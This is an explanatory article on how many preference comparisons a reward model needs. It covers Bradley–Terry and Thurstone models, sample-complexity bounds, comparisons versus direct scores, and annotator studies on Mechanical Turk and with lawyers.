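# How many preference comparisons a reward model needs: sample-complexity theory and real annotators

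## Preference comparisons, reward models and sample-complexity bounds

A preference comparison is one judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models collect these judgements, also called preference labels, from annotators, who are usually paid people but may be other AI models. The companies use the comparisons to train a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

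Human labels are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a fairly small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with much of the early data discarded. Buyers therefore have to decide how many labels they need. The relevant concept from learning theory is sample complexity, the number of labels that suffices to reach a stated error with a stated probability. Theorists have derived it for several versions of the comparison problem, though nearly always with some constants unspecified.

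### From one comparison to a trained policy

In *Lecture 8* of a course built on the book, Lambert asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One writes neat rhymed couplets and the other writes looser verse. Developers use preferences for tasks like this because they have no single correct answer.

In practice, both poems would normally come from the model under development or a closely related one, because models phrase things differently and a reward model works better on text similar to its training data. An annotator reads the two and picks one. The form may also let the annotator indicate how strong the preference is (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other), but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. Each training example then consists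 of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The chosen response may still be wrong, because the label records only that the annotator judged it better than the other.

The reward model learns from many such records to score the chosen responses above the rejected ones. Its use lies in scoring poems that no annotator has read. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, lay out the standard pipeline: developers first fine-tune a model on good demonstrations, then fit the reward model, then adjust the policy to maximise the average of

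r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the fine-tuned model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. During this last stage the reward model scores responses by the thousand with no annotator in the room.

Developers now supplement human comparisons with cheaper signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how, in mathematics and coding, they can often check an answer automatically against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label less than one cent, and reports that AI feedback became the default for preference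 labelling. Yet the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, and nobody outside them knows how much of it they use relative to the cheaper signals.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes separate training runs for science and coding, for agentic tasks, and for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety run used a reward model trained exclusively on human preference data from several vendors. It also used AI judges, which the developers could adjust without waiting for new human data, and automatic checks for instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words". A safety check overrode everything else, which was justified because, in one audit, the reward model gave 3 or more out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the safety policy. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* reports that human raters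 also evaluated the finished model, and preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind side-by-side comparison over 1,276 tasks.

Microsoft's annotators scored several responses side by side from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two, and the reward model learned to predict the scores as text. Most of the theory assumes two-way choices and a particular formula linking them to scores, so it applies only loosely to a design like Microsoft's.

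### Two models of how annotators choose

The formula is usually the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every response has a true score r, and that an annotator prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward gap is the difference r(A) − r(B). Suppose the rhymed goldfish poem has a true score of 3 and the loose one has a true score of 2. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so about 73 in 100 annotators should prefer the rhymed poem. The share who should prefer the higher-scoring poem is 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3, while a gap of 0 gives an even split.

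The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Doubling both scores, however, would increase the gap from 1 to 2 and the probability from 73% to 88%, so Raheja and Pochhi's description of the reward as "scale-free" is too strong.

In Louis Thurstone's older model, from 1927, the annotator perceives the gap plus a normally distributed random error, and picks A if the sum is positive. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 1 gives A an 84% chance of winning, and a gap of about 0.62 gives the 73% of the goldfish case. The two models' curves have nearly the same shape after rescaling. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats both models as members of one family, in which the win probability is a fixed S-shaped function of the gap divided by a noise level σ.

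To fit the Bradley–Terry model, developers minimise the logistic loss. For each comparison this is

−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) ]

that is, minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to what the annotator in fact chose. A reward model with a gap of 1 in favour of the rhymed poem pays 0.31 each time an annotator agrees and 1.31 each time one disagrees. Over a hundred annotators who split 73 to 27, that averages 0.58. A reward model with no opinion, gap 0, pays 0.69 on average. An overconfident one with a gap of 3 pays almost nothing for the 73 and about 3 for each of the 27, for an average of 0.86. The minimum falls at the true gap of 1. This is how a pile of yes-or-no answers can yield a size as well as a direction: the dissenters carry the information about size.

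The results above assume that some set of scores reproduces the annotators' choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no such scores exist, minimising the logistic loss still leads to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the annotators' real choice probabilities on the pairs compared. Whether real annotators fit the model has to be tested.

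### How to read a sample-complexity bound

Pukdee and colleagues also prove a bound that has all the usual parts on display. In slightly simplified form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average squared error in reward gaps ≤ (C / λ) · (R + M · √(log(2/δ) / n))

where n is the number of comparisons. Everything else in the line comes from an assumption.

R measures the richness of the function class, which is the set of score functions the reward model can represent. A more flexible class can fit more chance patterns in the data, so its R is larger. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true score function and that all scores in the class stay within fixed limits, which also determine M. λ depends on the distribution of pairs, meaning which responses annotators compare and how often, and measures how well those comparisons connect all the responses whose scores matter. The theorem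 also assumes that annotators choose exactly according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true score; other theorems allow flipped or arbitrarily wrong answers. The left side of the inequality is the measure of error. δ is the chance of drawing a sample for which the inequality fails, so 1 − δ is the confidence.

A figure for "the number of comparisons needed" is incomplete without these five things. Tightening some of them takes many more comparisons than tightening others. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes 44% more comparisons if the last term of the bound is to stay the same size, while halving that term at the same confidence takes four times as many.

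The theorem gives an upper bound on the error of a specific method, here minimising the logistic loss. Another method might need fewer labels, or a sharper proof might show that this one does. A lower bound limits any such improvement by showing that every possible method has at least a certain error on the hardest problem in the class. When the upper and lower bounds depend on n in the same way, theorists call the common expression the minimax rate, which is the error of the best possible method on the hardest problem.

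Shah and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor. They consider d items, each with its own unknown score, and a set of pairs fixed in advance. Once the number of comparisons n passes a threshold, no method can push the worst-case squared error in reward gaps, averaged over the pairs compared, below a constant times σ²d/n. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which for Bradley–Terry means minimising the logistic loss, achieves this rate. The minimax rate is therefore σ²d/n, and twice as many items need about twice as many comparisons for the same error. Pukdee and colleagues' bound also covers this case, but it is looser, shrinking as 1/√n rather than 1/n. The slower rate comes from their more general proof, and a buyer who budgeted by it would pay for far more comparisons than necessary.

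The constants in these bounds make it hard to budget for comparisons. For 1,000 items with scores between −1 and 1, σ equal to 1, Bradley–Terry annotators, and a target squared error of 0.1, the rate without constants implies 10,000 comparisons. But Shah and colleagues' two bounds also contain factors that depend on the range of scores. In this case, those factors put the lower bound at about 4,200 comparisons and the upper at about 227,000, which would cost between $4,200 and $2.3 million at Lambert's prices. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because it sets the remaining numerical constants to 1, and the theorem doesn't state their values.

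Most of this uncertainty is common to any two designs a planner might compare, so bounds are better for ranking designs than for estimating how many labels each one needs. If one choice of pairs makes λ ten times smaller than another, the difference is worth acting on whatever the value of C, but a 20% difference is much smaller than the looseness of the bounds. To estimate the actual number of labels, a planner needs a pilot batch from the annotators in question.

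### Three measures of error

Squared error in reward gaps is convenient for proofs, but practitioners more often report how often the reward model ranks two responses to the same prompt in the same order as the true score. Developers ultimately care about how much true reward the final policy loses because it was trained on an estimated score.

A small invented example shows how much a reward model's ranking accuracy and score accuracy can differ. A prompt has three possible responses with true scores 2, 1.9 and 0. The reference model produces each equally often, and β is 1. Under the objective that Raheja and Pochhi give, the best policy produces each response with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its score. One reward model ranks the responses correctly but puts their scores too close together, while another gets the scores nearly right but swaps the top two responses.

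| Reward model's scores | Pairs ordered correctly | Mean squared error in reward gaps | Policy's loss in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 3 of 3 | 2.16 | 0.46 |
| 1.9, 2.0, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The reward model with perfect ordering yields the far worse policy, because its scores are so close together that training barely changes the policy. That policy still produces the worst response 30% of the time, against 7% for a policy trained on the true scores. A developer who knew the scores were compressed could recover most of the loss by cutting β to a tenth of its value, but the compression can't be detected from an accuracy figure.

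There is at least a firm connection between the first two measures. Pukdee and colleagues note that a reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the reward gap is smaller than the true gap. A model with small squared error will therefore order well-separated pairs correctly but may misorder near-ties.

The third measure is harder to determine because it depends on responses the policy produces only after the annotators have finished. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". According to Raheja and Pochhi, in a typical long training run the reward model's score keeps rising as the policy moves away from its reference model, while the true reward rises for a time and then falls.

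## Choosing between comparisons and scores

A developer can ask annotators to score each response instead of choosing the better of two. People often find comparing easier, which is one reason preference datasets consist mostly of comparisons. But comparisons leave some facts about a reward function undetermined, however many the developer collects.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose annotators always picked the response with the higher true score. Three poems with true scores of 0, 1 and 10 would then produce the same answers as three poems with scores of 0, 9 and 10. Any change that keeps the scores in the same order (a monotone transformation) leaves every answer the same, so without further assumptions, perfect comparisons determine only a ranking. If the score is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as its length and the number of rhymes, comparisons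 can also determine the ratios between the weights, but not their size. Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regression with Comparisons* that doubling every weight changes no answer.

If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, we can also infer the size of the gaps from their disagreements, as in the goldfish example. Xu and colleagues call such results "unnatural" because the sizes come entirely from the assumed shape of the noise.

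Even under Bradley–Terry, comparisons don't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores doesn't affect the comparisons. The theorems of Shah and colleagues require the compared pairs to link all the items, directly or through a chain of other items, because otherwise the scores of unlinked groups could shift relative to each other without affecting any answer. In a preference dataset, the responses to each prompt form a separate group. The reward model still outputs some level for each prompt, but that level comes from its architecture and training, and the annotators' answers don't correct it.

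This is harmless for the standard use of a reward model. The policy chooses among responses to a given prompt, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change which mix of responses is best. The constants also cancel when a developer compares the average reward of two policies on the same prompts. But they matter if the developer sets a threshold, such as sending every response with a score below 0 to a human reviewer, because bad responses will slip through on prompts whose constant is high. They also distort a search for the prompts on which the policy does worst. For these uses, the developer needs direct scores or comparisons between responses to different prompts.

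Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons are inadequate even for ordinary training. Suppose one policy does better on a medical prompt and another does better on a request for a poem. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method will produce the same policy for both, and that policy will be wrong for one of them. Therefore, no method that relies only on comparisons can always select the best available policy.

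The proof assumes answers without noise. A defender of Bradley–Terry can reply that real annotators do disagree, and that their disagreement shows the size of each improvement. Whitfill and Slocum respond that nearly every annotator will prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs large score gaps of about the same size. This objection is strong, because the rate of agreement measures how easily people can see a difference, and an easily seen difference may be trivial. They also object that most datasets contain only one answer per pair, which is too few to calculate a frequency. That is less convincing, since a reward model pools the answers to many similar pairs.

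### Noise per judgement

If either format would meet the developer's needs, the choice depends on accuracy. One might expect scores to be more accurate, and their advantage to increase as the problem grows, because a score from 0 to 100 seems to carry far more information than a choice between two options. Scores can also be turned into comparisons by subtraction.

Shah and colleagues prove that the size of the problem makes no difference. Suppose a developer spreads n judgements evenly over d items. If they are scores, each item gets n/d of them, and averaging gives a squared error per item of

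σ_c² · d/n

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. If they are comparisons with noise level σ, the error follows the σ² · d/n rate given earlier, times a factor that doesn't depend on n or d. Once there are enough judgements for the theorem to apply, the format that is better for 100 items is therefore also better for 100,000, and only the noise in a single judgement matters.

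The theorem gives little guidance on how much noise is too much. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) gives numerical constants for an earlier version. With those constants, true scores between −1 and 1, and σ equal to 1, comparisons are guaranteed to do better only if scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and scores are guaranteed to do better only if they are about 240 times less noisy. Every realistic case falls between these thresholds, so neither guarantee applies.

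For items of nearly equal quality, a direct calculation under Thurstone's model gives a much sharper answer. Comparisons spread over all pairs then have a squared error of about 0.79 · σ² · d/n, so they beat the same number of scores if σ is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. Now suppose that annotators compare two responses by privately scoring each and subtracting. The errors in the two scores would combine, σ would be 1.41 times σ_c, and direct scores would win. Comparisons are thus worth asking for only if people do something better than subtraction. (When the items differ widely in quality, comparisons need a larger advantage still, because an answer on which everyone agrees says little about the size of a gap.)

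Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each, and randomly assigned each worker to compare items or to score them. They converted the scores into comparisons by subtraction and counted the wrong answers in both groups. Two of the tasks, on taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so their error figures measure disagreement among workers.

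| Task | Error, comparing | Error, subtracting scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
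| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Workers who compared items made fewer errors than those who scored them on six of the seven tasks, though several of the differences were small. The exception was judging taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, which is the task most like judging a chatbot's prose. The times are for a whole task, in which the comparing group saw the same items in pairs, so they don't show that a single comparison was faster than a single score.

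The researchers also estimated the true values from five workers' answers at a time, for the three tasks where the data allowed it. On city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. On spelling, where the two formats had been almost equally noisy, scores had slightly less error, at 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons still ordered the items better on all three tasks. A developer who only needs a ranking therefore has more reason to use comparisons than one who needs to know how far apart the items are.

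Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgements in each format on items whose true values are known, and using those judgements to estimate each format's noise level before choosing between them.

### Combining many comparisons with a few scores

A developer can also collect both comparisons and scores. Xu and colleagues study how few scores are enough when comparisons are plentiful. They describe each item by d features and propose two algorithms for predicting the scores of items that nobody has judged, which a reward model must also do.

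Ranking-Regression is for functions that may have any shape, provided that similar items have similar scores (formally, the functions are Lipschitz, meaning that the difference in score is at most a constant times the distance between the items' features). It works as follows:

1. Rank N items from worst to best using comparisons.
2. Collect direct scores for m of them, chosen at random.
3. Smooth the scores by isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of values that never decrease along the ranking. If four items in ascending order have scores of 2, 5, 3 and 7, the smoothed values are 2, 4, 4 and 7.
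4. Give each unscored item the value of the nearest scored item below it in the ranking.
5. To predict the score of a new item, find the ranked item with the most similar features and use its value.

If the ranking is perfect, the average squared error is about

m^(−2/3) + N^(−2/d)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Xu and colleagues write n for N, but it counts ranked items, and ranking them takes many more comparisons than there are items. Mistakes in the ranking add a term that depends on their frequency.

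Scores alone would give an error of about m^(−2/(2+d)), which falls very slowly when there are many features. With ten features and a target of 0.1, the formula implies a million scores. Ranking-Regression brings each of its two error terms down to 0.1 with 32 scores and a ranking of 100,000 items. However, a complete ranking of that many items takes about 1.5 million comparisons even if every answer is correct, so the total number of judgements goes up. The method is therefore worth using only if comparisons are cheaper than scores, or if the developer already has a ranking from another source.

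The researchers prove that no other method can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors. For m^(−2/3), they construct a family of functions that all rise in the same direction and therefore rank the items identically, so only the noisy scores can be used to distinguish between them. For N^(−2/d), they suppose that the developer knows the exact score of every ranked item. A new item will still lie some distance from the nearest ranked one, and the ranking gives no information about the space between them. With d features, that distance shrinks only as N^(−1/d).

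Comparison Linear Regression assumes that an item's score is a weighted sum of its features. If item x has a higher score than item x′, the weighted sum of the differences x − x′ must be positive. The algorithm can therefore use the comparisons to train a linear classifier that predicts "better" or "worse" from feature differences. The classifier's weights give the direction of the true weights, meaning the ratios between them, but not their overall length. The algorithm finds the length by fitting a single multiplier that brings the classifier's weighted sums as close as possible to m direct scores.

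With error-free comparisons, and features that follow a fairly regular distribution, the squared error is about

1/m + d/n for passive collection, with pairs drawn at random
1/m + exp(−n/d) for active collection, with pairs chosen in the light of earlier answers

again leaving out constants and logarithms. Wrong answers add a term in ν, the share of comparisons that are wrong. Scores alone would give d/m.

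Take 1,000 features and a target of 0.01 for each term. Scores alone would require 100,000 judgements. The passive version requires 100 scores and 100,000 comparisons, so it swaps almost every score for a comparison and saves nothing unless comparisons are cheaper. The active version requires 100 scores and about 4,600 comparisons. (The published passive rate is pessimistic. The proof bounds the square of the error in direction, so with error-free answers d/n could become (d/n)², and 10,000 random comparisons would do.)

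Here too, a lower bound shows that no number of comparisons can reduce the 1/m term. If two sets of weights point in the same direction, but one has a length close to zero and the other a length of 1/√m, all comparisons come out the same for both, and m noisy scores are too few to tell them apart reliably. In *Interactive Linear Regression with Pairwise Comparisons*, a shorter paper on the same algorithm, Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that if m + 2n is less than d, the error stays above a fixed constant, even with active collection. This is because a comparison can't contain more information than the exact scores of both items, and fewer than d exact scores leave at least one direction of the weights undetermined.

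A linear function with d features has d unknown weights. Comparisons can determine the d − 1 ratios between them, leaving only the length of the weight vector for scores to determine. The number of scores needed therefore doesn't have to depend on d, but the number of comparisons still does.

In simulations with 50 features and noise in both comparisons and scores, Xu and colleagues gave every method enough money to buy 50 scores. Comparison Linear Regression with random pairs beat the methods that used only scores when a score cost more than about five times as much as a comparison. With active collection, a ratio of about three was enough.

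Preference data don't quite fit either algorithm, because both assume that annotators can compare any two items. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, they produce a separate ranking for each prompt. Xu and colleagues mention an extension of Ranking-Regression to separate rankings, but its error bound has an m^(−2/3) term for each ranking, where m is now the number of scores in that ranking. A dataset with 10,000 prompts would therefore need scores for every prompt, and most of the saving would disappear. In the linear algorithm, any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of x − x′, so only scores can determine its weight. Neither problem matters to a developer who needs only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, but one who wants a threshold that works across prompts should expect to need far more scores than the error rates for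 unrestricted comparisons would suggest.

### Rental prices

Xu and colleagues also tried the methods on real judgements. They showed Mechanical Turk workers descriptions of Airbnb listings in Seattle. Some workers estimated the price per night of one listing, and others chose the more expensive of two. The researchers collected five estimates for each of 357 listings and two answers for each of 1,841 random pairs.

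| | Direct comparisons | Comparisons derived from price estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the real price | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| Disagreement among workers | 16.4% | 29.5% |
| Average time per answer | 64 s | 63 s |

Workers took no longer to compare two listings than to estimate the price of one, even though they had twice as much to read. Deriving a comparison from two price estimates therefore took about twice as long as making one directly, and the derived comparisons were wrong more often.

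The difference in disagreement is probably exaggerated. The researchers measured how often an answer differed from the majority for that pair, which makes small groups look more unanimous than large ones. If a fifth of all workers would take the minority view on each pair, groups of two would show an average disagreement of only 16%. The derived comparisons combine five estimates for each listing, so their groups are larger. The first row isn't affected, because it is based on real prices rather than the majority answer.

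The researchers then trained models on the answers to predict either a listing's real price or the workers' average estimate. For the same total working time, both algorithms beat methods that used only price estimates. Active learning helped Comparison Linear Regression moderately when the target was the workers' average estimate. It made little difference when the target was the real price, and nearly a third of the comparisons were wrong about real prices. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since active learning usually helps most when answers are fairly reliable. Active learning also had limited scope to help because, with only ten features, the error stopped falling after about 50 comparisons.

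### Judging long responses

A response from a language model may run to several pages and take longer to grasp than a listing or a photograph. The most direct evidence on long responses comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work at three levels of quality, under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate. On each task, a lawyer either scored three pieces against a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

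The lawyers favoured the piece with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when they compared pieces and 54.2% of the time when they scored them with a rubric. Chance would give 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score 4.73 minutes. Pooling all the judgements on each task gave an average rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

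However, the better pieces also tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker piece in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, and asked lawyers to compare again. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, comparisons would have been right about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment may understate the advantage of comparisons over rubrics, because thorough legal work often has to be long, and because the rubric scores may have benefited from length too. The experiment also tested particular rubrics, which gave pieces of different quality the same points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria. A single overall score might have done better or worse.

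The time saving may not carry over either. *JudgmentBench* notes that the lawyers may have compared quickly by relying on shortcuts such as length. When annotators have to read closely, reading takes most of the time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. Annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, 9% longer.

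The evidence on AI judges is mixed. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that absolute scores were 4.5 times as noisy as comparisons. But this calculation uses Thurstone's model with a single noise level, and the paper's estimates of that level range from 5.8 to 25.5 depending on the quality gap between responses. The model also implies that accuracy rises with the gap, yet the judge was right 64.4% of the time when responses were three quality levels apart and 56.2% when they were four apart, though the last figure rests on just 53 pairs. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference in agreement between AI judges' direct comparisons and comparisons derived from their scores.

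If annotators spend most of their time reading, a developer should collect more than a binary choice from each reading. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for over 25,000 pairs. Annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. To test whether the amounts captured what comparisons miss, the researchers had annotators choose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model that the annotator preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on plain choices. The money was hypothetical, and a real model has to handle far more than three prompts, but the test does address how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another, which plain comparisons leave open. Scoring several responses side by side, as Microsoft AI does, also captures both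 their order and their level of quality in one reading.

Even with these studies, a developer still needs to run the pilot that Shah and colleagues recommend. Open-ended responses have no known true scores to check the pilot against, but the developer can follow the design of *JudgmentBench* instead, generating responses of equal length and deliberately different quality, then measuring which format recovers the intended order more often per hour of annotators' time.

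## Estimating how many labels are needed when annotators fit the model

The simplest estimate of how many comparisons to buy assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Real annotators depart from the model, and their errors usually increase the number needed, so this estimate is a baseline.

### The information in one label

Suppose k annotators judge the same pair, and each prefers response A with probability p. The developer can work backwards from the share who chose A to the reward gap. For large k, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

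1 / √(k · p(1 − p))

Statisticians call p(1 − p) the Fisher information in one label. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Near-certain answers carry little information about the size of the gap because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out at large gaps. At a gap of 4, 98.2% of annotators prefer A, and at a gap of 5, 99.3% do, so the developer has to count the few who prefer B to tell the two gaps apart.

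The same answers are good evidence about which response is better. The table shows how many labels a developer needs on a single pair for a majority vote to pick the better response 95% of the time, and how many to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2.

| Reward gap | Annotators who prefer the better response | Labels to get the order right | Labels to estimate the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
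| 0.2 | 55% | 270 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 130 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 | 240 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 | 1,400 |

As the reward gap between two responses widens, it takes fewer labels to tell which is better but more to estimate the size of the gap. Only near-ties are hard to order, and choosing the wrong side of a near-tie loses little true reward. A developer who cares only about order can therefore use far fewer labels. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), for example, evaluates reward models by the share of pairs they order correctly.

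### Separate items

In the simplest case, the developer wants to estimate a separate score for each of d items. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that fitting the model is then a form of logistic regression. The input for each comparison is a list of d numbers, with 1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Only differences between scores affect the win probabilities, so there are d − 1 unknowns. With 1,000 items, 999 unknowns determine the win probabilities for all 499,500 pairs, so the number of labels needed grows with the number of items rather than the number of pairs.

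Shah and colleagues proved a minimax rate of σ²d/n for the squared error averaged over the n comparisons, so a pair that annotators compared twice as often counts twice as much. The rate is the same for every connected set of pairs, but only because the average excludes pairs that nobody compared. The errors on those pairs can be much larger, depending on how well the compared pairs connect the items.

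The shape of the average logistic loss near the true scores explains why maximum-likelihood fitting achieves this rate when σ = 1. With infinitely many labels, the loss would be lowest exactly at the true scores. With n labels, chance disagreements give the loss a small gradient there, so some wrong scores have a lower loss than the true ones. Each label contributes a random amount to this gradient, with mean zero and variance p(1 − p). The scores can move in d − 1 independent directions, and the squared gradient summed over all of them is about p(1 − p) · d/n.

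The loss also curves upwards, and its curvature is p(1 − p) as well. The tilt lowers the loss in proportion to the distance from the true scores, whereas the curvature raises it in proportion to the square of that distance. Far from the true scores the curvature dominates, so the lowest point can't be far away. Its distance is about the tilt divided by the curvature, which makes the squared error

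p(1 − p) · (d/n) / (p(1 − p))² = d / (n · p(1 − p))

This is about 4d/n if every pair is nearly even.

Shah and colleagues prove the lower bound with a counting argument. They construct a set of possible score lists that are all close to one another, and the number of lists grows exponentially with d. Identifying the true list takes information proportional to d. If the lists differ by a typical gap error of ε, each comparison provides information at most proportional to ε², so no method can succeed unless n · ε² is at least a constant times d.

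When pairs differ in how lopsided they are, the upper bound becomes pessimistic. It combines the greatest variance any pair can have, 0.25, with the smallest curvature, although no pair has both. For scores between −1 and 1, the largest gap is 2 and the smallest curvature is 0.105, so the bound is 0.25/0.105², or about 23, times d/n. (The written proof is looser still and gives about 514, because it overstates how much one label can contribute to the tilt. Using the actual variance restores the factor in the published theorem.)

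In large samples, variance and curvature partly cancel on each pair, and the true error lies between 4(d − 1)/n and 9.5(d − 1)/n. For the earlier example of 1,000 items and a target squared error of 0.1, the developer would need between 40,000 and 95,000 comparisons. This range is far narrower than the one from the worst-case bounds.

### Rewards that depend on features

A reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it can't learn a separate score for each response. Fang and colleagues describe it as the same regression, with one shared function of the prompt and response replacing the separate scores. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the simplest such function, a weighted sum of d features. The features come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed,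 and the developer fits only the d weights.

Their bound, squared and written out, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average squared error in reward gaps + λ · (squared error in the weights) ≤ C · [ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ]

The average is again over the pairs that annotators compared. C is an unspecified constant, and B is the greatest length that the vector of weights can have. The analyst chooses λ, a small number that keeps the bound valid when the compared pairs leave some combination of features untested. If they test every combination, λ can be zero. The remaining symbol, γ, is the smallest curvature:

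γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−g) + exp(g))

where g is the largest possible reward gap. This is simply p(1 − p) at that gap. If every list of features has a length of at most L, a single score lies between −LB and LB, and so g is 2LB. The published lemma has LB in place of 2LB, but the proof derives 2LB. This is no small slip, because for a largest gap of 4 it makes the required number of comparisons look 35 times smaller than the proof supports.

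The argument is the same as for separate items, which are the special case where each item has its own feature. The number of labels now depends on the number of features, so scoring a million possible responses takes no more labels than scoring a thousand. Higher confidence also requires few extra comparisons. With 1,000 features, going from 95% to 99.9% adds only 0.4%.

The guarantee still covers only the kinds of pairs that annotators saw. Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy that simply picks the highest-scoring response can do badly when the chosen pairs cover some responses poorly.

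### Why the range of rewards matters

The factor 1/γ² is about 91 when the largest gap is 2, about 3,200 when it is 4, and about 8.9 million when it is 8. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this kind of growth to a conversion. Comparisons directly measure win probabilities, and the analyst has to convert an error in a win probability into an error in reward:

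error in reward gap ≈ error in win probability / (p(1 − p))

An error of one percentage point in the win probability p becomes an error of about 0.04 in the reward gap if the responses are equally good, and about 0.57 if the true gap is 4. The conversion factor is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows exponentially for large gaps because p(1 − p) is then close to exp(−gap). Worst-case proofs apply the largest factor to every pair, and the bound of Zhu and colleagues contains the square of that factor.

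Large gaps are common in practice. Chen and colleagues give the example of questions with a single correct answer, where one response almost always beats another. They also warn against always comparing the policy's responses with those of a much weaker model. The policy's response then wins nearly every time, even when it is far from the best available, and the labels give little guidance on how to improve it. (Their own algorithm avoids the exponential factor by updating the model that supplies the second response.)

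Part of the dependence on the range of scores is unavoidable. Shah and colleagues prove that if scores can be arbitrarily large, every method has an infinite worst-case error, however many labels it uses. This is because there is always some chance that the better item wins every comparison, in which case the answers put no upper limit on the scores.

When scores are bounded, however, the number of labels needed depends on which pairs the developer compares. Measuring a gap of 8 directly, with a standard error of 0.2, takes about 75,000 labels. If three other responses divide the gap into four steps of 2, measuring each step and adding the results takes about 3,800 labels in total for the same standard error.

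The exponential factor also disappears when only the order of responses matters. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studies a linear reward whose features follow a normal distribution. Its method subtracts the loser's features from the winner's in each comparison, averages the differences, and corrects for the features' variances and correlations. The result points in the same direction as the true weights, which is enough to order any two responses, but its length differs from theirs by an unknown factor. If the features are independent and have a variance of 1, this length rises towards about 1.13 as the true weights grow. Because the length doesn't shrink, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy in direction doesn't grow exponentially with the rewards.

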